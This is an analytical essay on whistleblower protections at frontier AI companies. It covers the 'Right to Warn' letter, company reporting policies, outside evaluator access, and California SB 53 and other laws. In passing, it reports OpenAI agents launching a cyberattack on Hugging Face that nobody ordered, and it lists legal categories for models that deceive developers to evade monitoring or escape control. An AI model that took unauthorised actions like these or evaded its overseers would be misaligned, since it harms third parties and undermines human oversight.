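Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published their letter on June 4, 2024, less than three weeks after Altman's apology. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
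2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with those recipients or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

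OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. The second and third call for reporting channels and tolerance of criticism, and would leave the company's secrets protected. Only the fourth would excuse an employee for publicly breaking a confidentiality agreement, and the argument for it has several steps.

The signatories begin by claiming that AI companies hold a lot of non-public information about what their models can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. Few people dispute this, and the companies' falling transparency scores support it.

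Next, they argue that nobody can rely on the companies to share this information voluntarily. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and in 2024 they had only weak obligations to tell governments anything and none to tell the public. This premise is weaker now that California requires safety reports, but those reports would leave out many of the facts an insider might reveal, such as a team's private doubts about a test.

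The signatories therefore argue that current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may itself be failing to act. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, wrote that OpenAI's safety framework was thorough, but that an employee who saw managers ignore it could turn only to the company.

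The signatories' last premise is that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the dangers of AI are not yet regulated. An employee who reveals a danger could therefore have no legal protection. The signatories conclude that companies should promise not to retaliate. They accept that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they say, employees should be free to go to the public.

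The premises make a good case that employees need someone outside the company to report to, but a weaker case that they should be able to tell everyone. A regulator with technical staff and a duty of secrecy could act on most warnings without publishing a company's methods, and the signatories treat public disclosure as a last resort. The signatories also don't explain who decides that a process is inadequate or has failed. In June 2024, hardly any company could have shown that it had the process they described, so an employee who accepted their reasoning could have gone straight to the public.

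### Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who shared many of the signatories' worries about AI, called the letter a serious error. He agreed that some form of whistleblower protection is necessary, but thought this version would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they judged they should. He also thought confidential information from a frontier company can be "outright dangerous" in the wrong hands, even if the person disclosing it means well.

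Achiam's main argument was about trust. He wrote that people at AI companies had always been free to talk publicly about the risk of catastrophe, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't share confidential information. If safety researchers reserved the right to share it, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings and showing them sensitive work. The researchers would then know less about the dangers and be less able to prevent them. Achiam would have preferred a narrower letter about discussing risks without revealing confidential material.

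Some facts are dangerous to make public. For example, an employee who publicly describes an unfixed flaw in a company's security also reveals it to thieves. Other facts, such as the date managers cancelled a safety test, seem hard for a hostile reader to exploit.

The prediction about trust is harder to assess. Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that colleagues had often brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns, knowing that she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But she was describing objections made inside the company. Her colleagues might have been more guarded if they had expected her to publish what she heard.

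Achiam's history is also too generous to the companies. Until two weeks before he wrote, OpenAI's standard exit papers forbade former employees to criticise the company at all, even using public facts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he received a formal warning for reporting weak security internally, in a memo to the board. This is only his account, but if it is accurate, confidentiality was not the only limit in practice on what staff could say.

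Achiam's concern about the letter's wording and the signatories' concern about the gap they wanted to fill are both persuasive. A company could address most of both by naming the outsiders who may receive confidential warnings and stating how long it has to respond before an employee may go further. The case for public disclosure is weaker where such a route works, so what the companies have since put in writing matters.

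### The written policies

OpenAI was the first frontier company to publish its reporting policy, in October 2024, and expanded it from three pages to thirteen in January 2026. The policy applies to employees, interns and contractors, though contractors are supposed to go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. It covers both misconduct, which means breaches of law or company policy and health and safety risks in the workplace, and safety concerns, which are good-faith worries that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy's examples of safety concerns include gaps in testing before a launch and failures to follow the company's safety framework.

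OpenAI employees can report concerns to managers, to the legal and compliance teams or through a hotline. The company says it cannot access the technical data that might identify an anonymous caller. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, it may check in again with the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

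Employees may also go to an outside authority without telling the company. The policy lists several federal agencies, the US Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, but not journalists, campaign groups or outside evaluators. On its website, OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it forbids current and former employees to do except in protected disclosures. The company justifies this restriction partly by the importance of its technology to US national security.

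An appendix for the European Union goes further, explaining that the law there may protect an employee who speaks to the media or a civil society group in limited circumstances. These include cases where the employee has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, where the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or where the employee reasonably fears that a report to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This protection is close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter but has clearer conditions. OpenAI still employs people in the EU under this law, which suggests that such a rule can work.

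The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) had reviewed the 2024 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy with outside legal experts and discussed its findings with the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier company. AIWI counts eight of its thirteen recommendations as at least partly adopted. The compliance team now coordinates reports, which is an important improvement. AIWI had objected to the legal team's large role because company lawyers have a duty to protect the company.

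AIWI's remaining criticisms concern disputes between the company and an employee. The policy gives no route of appeal. It also leaves unclear how independent the compliance team is from executives, and whether an employee could enforce the company's promise not to retaliate in court, beyond the protections the law already guarantees. AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that internal whistleblowers bring more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure would also be high if most people reported internally, so it doesn't show that internal reports are riskier than external ones.

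Anthropic has published less. According to AIWI, it has released a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Askell mentioned in 2024 that an anonymous hotline existed for such reports. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed several of them. Anthropic answered that its general whistleblowing policy was not public, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). But *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), also from the institute, notes that Anthropic described three reporting channels on its website and gave the institute further details about confidentiality, retaliation and external reports.

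xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also told the institute that it had a non-public policy. Asked why it kept the policy private, it answered that the policy applied only to xAI employees, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). This is a weak reason, because people deciding whether to join a company, and outsiders judging whether to trust it, also have an interest in how it treats warnings. AIWI found in January 2026 that Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies either.

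Neither AIWI's comparison nor the institute's survey covers Microsoft. Shane Jones's dispute with the company shows only how it handled one safety concern.

| Company | Is the policy public? | Who may report? | About what? | To whom? | Anonymously? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Employees, interns and contractors; in the EU also former employees and others | Misconduct and AI safety | Managers, compliance, a hotline or an outside authority | Yes |
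| Anthropic | In part | Employees | AI safety, including breaches of its safety framework | Three reporting channels | Yes, for breaches of the framework |
| xAI | No | xAI employees | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Google DeepMind | No | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Meta | No | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Microsoft | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

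AIWI argues that companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have stronger ones than OpenAI's. That is a reasonable guess, since a company with an excellent policy would gain from publishing it, but some may treat all personnel documents as private. Publishing a policy more certainly benefits employees, who can read it before they take the job and hold the company to it afterwards.

Even OpenAI's policy does not meet all four principles. It offers an anonymous hotline and access to regulators, but no independent organisation that employees may take confidential concerns to. Outside the EU appendix, it makes no exception for public disclosure after other routes have failed.

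### Public worry and private facts

The unwritten rules let staff say more in public than an outsider might expect. Before he lost his job, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted that he worked there and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so. A third researcher, Jasmine Wang, and 1,385 other people signed a petition for the US government to pace AI development. Wang guessed that the signatories were 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier companies. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these posts.

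Few industries would tolerate employees saying publicly that their product may kill everyone, but AI companies have reasons to. Their leaders have long given similar warnings, so it would be awkward to punish staff for agreeing with them. Tolerance also helps with recruitment, because many safety researchers would not join a company that forbade them to discuss the risks they came to work on. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in October 2026, and the two sides dispute whether their outspokenness played any part.

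The norm that Achiam described lets employees say that AI is dangerous, but not reveal confidential facts such as the test result that led them to think so. Outsiders therefore hear few verifiable facts and plenty of opinions they cannot check.

Staff also differ in how safe they feel speaking publicly. Neel Nanda signed the "Right to Warn" letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and said he had no particular complaint about his employer. All four signatories who then worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

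In 2024, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, described the pressures against criticizing AI companies. She said the threat to her equity had never affected her decisions. Confidentiality agreements mattered more, because they cover any criticism based on something a person saw inside a company, and so did the companies' informal power. A company that disliked someone's criticism could become less keen to work with them, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly, or make life harder for their friends on the staff. Barnes added that many researchers preferred to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

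METR has adopted a similar norm for its own staff. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells them not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They may make specific points that public evidence supports, such as that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, but should avoid sweeping judgements. An evaluator whose staff talked loosely about what they had learned in confidence would soon lose its access. But the norm also means that METR's staff may know something worrying about a company and be unable to mention it outside an agreed report.

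### Talking to outside evaluators

An outside evaluator such as METR could give employees an option between a company hotline and the press, since its staff understand the technology and can promise confidentiality. But employees need to know what they may tell it, which the companies were still working out in 2026.

Some contact came through informal friendships between researchers. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, he says he got permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Other contact was part of a formal inquiry, in which Korbak was on the team OpenAI assigned to help METR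 investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says he and Greenblatt, one of the investigators, messaged each other on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted app. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal.

These accounts suggest that permission to talk to someone did not make clear which topics staff could discuss or which app they could use. The dismissed researchers wrote in their open letter that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI maintains that its policies on sensitive information were clear.

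Anthropic announced a more formal arrangement with the outside evaluator METR on October 15, 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

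Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this group and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.

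The arrangement is much better for employees than a general ban. Someone at Anthropic who thinks managers have misread a safety test can, with the company's permission, tell an informed outsider, who can then publish a conclusion. The arrangement also weakens Achiam's prediction that people who are free to publish will lose access to sensitive work. However, METR can publish only within agreed limits, and the letter's fourth principle would have left much more to individual judgement.

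The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architectures (the models' internal designs). The first two exceptions are conventional. Excluding architectures is more contentious because, as the case of Astra shows, a model's design can be a safety concern as well as a trade secret. Anthropic told staff that information about architectures has a high risk of leaking.

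METR can partly solve the problem by testing. If a new design hides a model's reasoning, METR may be able to measure the effect by checking how often a monitor misses bad behaviour, without knowing how the design works. Testing helps less while the company is still planning a design, which is when a warning would be easiest to act on. An employee who objected at that stage could raise the objection only inside Anthropic or with an authority that the law allows.

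On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

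OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators give employees less freedom to talk than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and Transluce can interview only researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the evaluators good choices, but he also concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

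Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes Apollo's explanation that under its terms it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule has a sensible purpose, because an employee may be mistaken and a published report gives a rumour authority. But it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm an embarrassing fact. Apollo is then allowed to report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

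Sharing a concern with an evaluator can still be risky for an employee. OpenAI's reporting policy protects good-faith reports to outside authorities, which it defines as government bodies and others that the law empowers to receive them, but it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee may be breaking the rules by telling someone from Apollo over dinner what their job allows them to tell the same person in an approved interview. Korbak, who says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties at all, wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors.

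## Which disclosures the law protects

In the United States, employees may have a legal right to break a company's confidentiality rules, depending on what they reveal, to whom, and where they work. Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for the AI industry, so much of the protection comes from California law, since most frontier developers have their headquarters there.

### Dangers that break no law

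Most whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal activity, as the "Right to Warn" signatories complained. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis by a legal research group, describes a hypothetical case that this leaves out. A company's tests show that users can fairly easily trick a model into giving very effective help with biological weapons. The company launches the model anyway, and one of the testers wants to warn the government. If the launch broke no law, California's general whistleblower statute would not stop the company from firing the tester for giving that warning.

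Illegality is a convenient test for protection because a court can decide whether a company broke a rule. Whether a model is too dangerous to launch is a matter of judgement, and researchers at the same company often disagree about it. A law that protected every report of danger could make it very hard to dismiss anyone on a safety team. Some laws do cover danger, though. LawAI notes that Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. A general fear that AI will cause harm would not meet that standard.

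No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has passed laws for particular industries, such as railways and food processing. Employees of publicly traded companies may have some protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but only if they report securities or shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. A tester who reported a danger at such a company would therefore have to argue that the company had misled investors about it. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clear public policy, but lawyers often can't predict whether this rule will cover a particular warning.

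### California Labor Code section 1102.5

California's general law covers every employee in the state, whatever the industry. Under the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for giving information about a violation to any of the following:

- a government or law enforcement agency
- a person with authority over the employee
- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation
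- a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry

The protection also applies when the employer only suspects that someone has made a report or is about to. Employees may also refuse to take part in an illegal activity.

The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The section does not define this phrase. In practice, employees must actually hold the belief, and it must be reasonable given what they know, but it need not be correct. An engineer who reads the test logs and concludes that the company lied to a regulator is still protected if an innocent explanation emerges later. An employee who has only heard a rumour is probably not protected.

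Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, which at an AI company could include much of what a safety researcher knows. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 helps a little. According to LawAI, it gives people immunity from lawsuits and prosecution if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But like section 1102.5, it does not protect a researcher who reveals a trade secret to explain a danger that breaks no law.

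The financial penalty is also small for a large AI company. An employer that breaks section 1102.5 owes the employee up to $10,000 for each violation, plus other remedies such as damages, and may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

### What SB 53 added

SB 53, in force since January 2026, narrows the gap in two ways, one of them indirect. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A large developer that launches a model in breach of its own framework is therefore breaking state law, and any employee in California may report this under section 1102.5. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees whom its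 own, narrower protections do not cover.

This may help more people than the new protections do, depending on what the company has promised. A framework that requires a particular test before launch gives employees something definite to report, while one that requires managers to "consider" the results leaves them with little more than a disagreement.

SB 53 also creates protections for people who report certain dangers when nobody has broken a law. They apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to catch only the largest models. A "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include:

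- harm from a catastrophic risk
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes injury, death or property damage
- loss of control of a model that causes injury or death
- a model deceiving its developer outside a test in order to evade monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A safety tester or security engineer is clearly covered. A pretraining researcher, like Jacob Coxon at Anthropic, probably is not, even though such a researcher may know more than most testers about the next model's capabilities. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says employers must give notice of these rights to all employees, but the statute requires notice only to covered employees. The new protections exclude contractors. An earlier draft of the bill included them, and a California Legislature analysis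 lists their removal among the changes.

#### Which dangers count

The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses either a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

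1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
3. evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in share value does not count as property damage, so employees can't reach the $1 billion threshold by predicting that a scandal would ruin the company. A risk also does not count if it comes from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

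LawAI criticised an earlier draft, which set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, because it could leave employees unprotected when they reported a grave danger. LawAI's example was a model that gives terrorists excellent guidance on conventional explosives. The final law lowered the threshold to 50, but its list of covered risks still doesn't include conventional explosives.

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the definition could be to apply. In July, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, which is the kind of conduct the law lists, but the attack killed nobody. An employee who saw the agents' message board in May and tried to warn the authorities would have needed reasonable cause to believe that such behaviour could lead to mass casualties or enormous damage. A specialist might well have believed this, but would have had to convince a court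 that the belief was reasonable at the time.

#### Who may receive the report

The new protections cover reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR. It also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office collects reports of critical safety incidents. An employee who takes evidence of a violation to that office can rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency, but one who reports a danger that involves no violation would be safer going to the attorney general.

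Companies may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports. Unlike section 1102.5, the new protections contain no exception for trade secrets.

#### The internal channel

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports from covered employees. Employees need only believe in good faith that their information shows a catastrophic danger or a violation. This is a lower standard than reasonable cause because it depends only on their honesty. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response, so it needs a way to contact employees without knowing their names.

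At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. This could be important because a chief executive would now have to break the law to keep a warning from the directors.

### How an employee proves retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for making a report, so California divides the burden of proof between the employee and the employer. SB 53 does this for claims under its own protections, and Labor Code section 1102.6 does essentially the same for claims under section 1102.5.

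The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment, though not necessarily the main one. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons without the report.

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that employees suing under section 1102.5 do not have to prove that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. For example, a company might dismiss a tester three weeks after she writes to the attorney general, and say it did so because she copied files to her own laptop. If she can show that her letter also played a part, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her for the copying alone, even if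 she admits that she copied the files.

SB 53 also lets a covered employee ask a court for temporary relief while the case continues, such as an order that the company stop retaliating. The court needs only reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. It can't prevent the company from disciplining or dismissing the employee for unrelated conduct.

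These rules strongly favour employees, but only after they have shown that their report qualifies. If a researcher told the wrong person, or described a danger outside the definition, the company does not have to prove anything. Much of the argument at an AI company is therefore likely to be about whether the report qualifies.

### Duty speech and old news

Safety researchers report dangers as part of their job. Section 1102.5 protects disclosures "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so an employer cannot deny a tester protection because filing a test result was just her job. SB 53 does not repeat those words, but its protections cover only people whose work involves these dangers, so they would protect almost nobody if they excluded reports made as part of the job.

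A tester may still find it hard to prove that she was dismissed for a protected disclosure. She may send managers a hundred worrying findings in a year, most of which will not be evidence of a violation or signs of a catastrophic danger. If the company dismisses her after the hundredth, she has to identify a finding that qualifies for protection and show that it contributed to the decision. The company can reply that it had welcomed the other ninety-nine. Because reporting findings is her job, it can also criticise her reports as poor performance, for instance by calling them late or badly argued, which would make little sense if she worked in accounts. Testers will find it easier to prove a claim if they have said plainly, in writing, that they believe a particular decision breaks the law or creates a particular danger.

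Court decisions have required federal employees who report wrongdoing as part of their job duties to prove "actual retaliation", according to a statement by Senator Charles Grassley republished by Capitol Releases. This is harder than showing that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden have introduced a bill to restore the easier test. The stricter test does not apply to staff at private AI companies, but it is a reason for any new law to specify which test applies to such reports.

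Section 1102.5 protects a report of a violation even if the recipient already knows about it. The California Supreme Court held this in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a case about a bar worker who had complained to the owner about unpaid wages. The owner had fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. SB 53 also uses the word "disclosing", so courts will probably read it the same way. If they do, a company could not successfully argue that a tester "disclosed" nothing because the managers she told already knew about the flaw when they launched the model.

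An earlier report can still make it harder to establish why an employee lost her job. If she raised a concern in May, kept her job all summer and lost it in October after talking to an outsider, the company will point out that it had tolerated the concern for months. She might answer that the company's attitude changed when she made a formal complaint or when a regulator became interested. The case could depend on when she made each report and who knew about it.

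### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill would fill much of the gap. Senator Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a companion bill in the House. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the bill is needed because AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from going to the federal government, including Congress.

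The text of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety. They could report three things:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
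- a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI

The last would fit William Saunders's testimony that hundreds of engineers could have taken OpenAI's most advanced models. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and has no list of weapons. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief that the company had broken the law, not proof.

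The bill would protect employees who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with authority over them or over the problem. It does not cover reports to the press. A dismissed employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. An employee who won would be reinstated and receive double back pay with interest, as well as compensation that includes legal costs. The burden of proof would be much like California's. No contract could waive these rights, including one that requires private arbitration before a lawsuit.

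### The amendments proposed in July 2026

The AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment support the bill but want to strengthen it. Their main objection, set out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), is to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Employees would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company had handled it badly. No comparable federal statute requires this, and a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. The two organizations propose protecting reports of a substantial and specific danger whether or not the company responded.

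The objection is sound, though a little overstated. The bill protects employees who *reasonably believe* that the company has failed to respond, so they would not have to prove that it had. Every frontier model has some dangerous capabilities, and without this condition the bill might protect employees who report dangers the company has already handled well. But nobody knows what counts as an appropriate response. Employees deciding whether to risk their careers need a clear answer, and courts could not give one for several years.

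Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover outside evaluators. METR's staff don't work for the companies whose models they examine, so the bill as written would probably not protect them from those companies. The proposal would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. A company could then face a lawsuit for retaliating against an evaluator who had reported it to a regulator. This seems at least as important as the change to the wording about danger, because companies are giving evaluators more and more access.

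The other proposals concern violations of state AI laws, retaliation and public disclosure. The bill currently covers only violations of federal law, although states have passed more of the rules on AI. Under the amendments, it would:

- cover violations of AI-related state law
- presume retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise, if it punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report
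- let employees recover lost equity as well as salary
- forbid retaliation through a person's immigration status
- allow fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation
- protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious

The last proposal is close to the fourth principle of the "Right to Warn" letter, and companies are likely to resist it more than the rest. The proposal on equity may matter most to senior researchers, whose shares can be worth far more than their salaries. Double back pay would be poor compensation for someone who had lost several million dollars in shares.

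### The attempt to fast-track the bill

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on November 5.

Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley's bill was probably not one of them, and Legal 500 names no senator who objected to it. Senator Rand Paul objected on September 16 to Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a way to shut down advanced models (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*,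 2026). The other bill was most likely Senator Mark Warner's, which *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) covered on October 1.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it and the president signs it before then. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the next Congress. The bill has supporters in both parties, so its prospects may depend less on the change of majority than on whether the new leaders find time for it.

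### Whether federal AI rules would override California's

Congress is also considering broader bills on frontier AI, and some versions would override state laws. A September draft from Senate negotiators would have overridden them and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Trahan's office, quoted by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, said the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

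Saxena lists the duties the bill would place on developers: publishing information, planning for severe risks, reporting safety incidents and submitting to outside review. The list does not include whistleblower protection, so the bill would be a poor substitute for Grassley's. The two could still work together, because a company that hid an incident would be breaking federal law and Grassley's bill would protect the employee who reported it.

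Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains that section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law. SB 53's ban on retaliation might also survive, since it is not obviously a transparency duty, but half of its protection covers reports that a company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. If Congress cancelled those rules, employees would have no violations of them to report. They would have to rely on the other half, which covers catastrophic danger, or report breaches of the new federal rules under section 1102.5.

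Trahan's November 19 revision would keep state laws with stronger protections in place, which would greatly reduce this risk. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. States also have other reasons to hesitate. A Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

### New York, the European Union and the United Kingdom

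New York already protects reports of danger in every industry. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors who reasonably believe that the employer is breaking the law or that its activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They may tell a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger. For a tester worried about a legal but dangerous launch, section 740 is simpler and broader than SB 53. An employee could also use it to report violations of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law.

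The EU protects people who report breaches of EU law. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a long list of subjects, and the AI Act extended it to violations of that act from August 2, 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and people who work for suppliers, if they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They may report suspected or likely breaches, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without technically breaking it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a launch that is legal in the United States may well break the law in Europe. The burden of proof also favours the whistleblower more than in California. Employees need only show that they made a report and suffered harm, and the employer must then prove that it had good reasons for its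 actions.

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a risk to anyone's health or safety. The conditions are stricter for reports to a regulator, and stricter still for reports to the press. Workers who go to a regulator must choose one that the government has designated for the subject, and must reasonably believe the allegation is substantially true. Those who go to the press must usually also have tried another route first or have a good reason for not doing so, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have behaved reasonably overall. A dismissed worker's case is harder to win than in California, because the disclosure must be the only or main reason for the dismissal.

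### One warning under six laws

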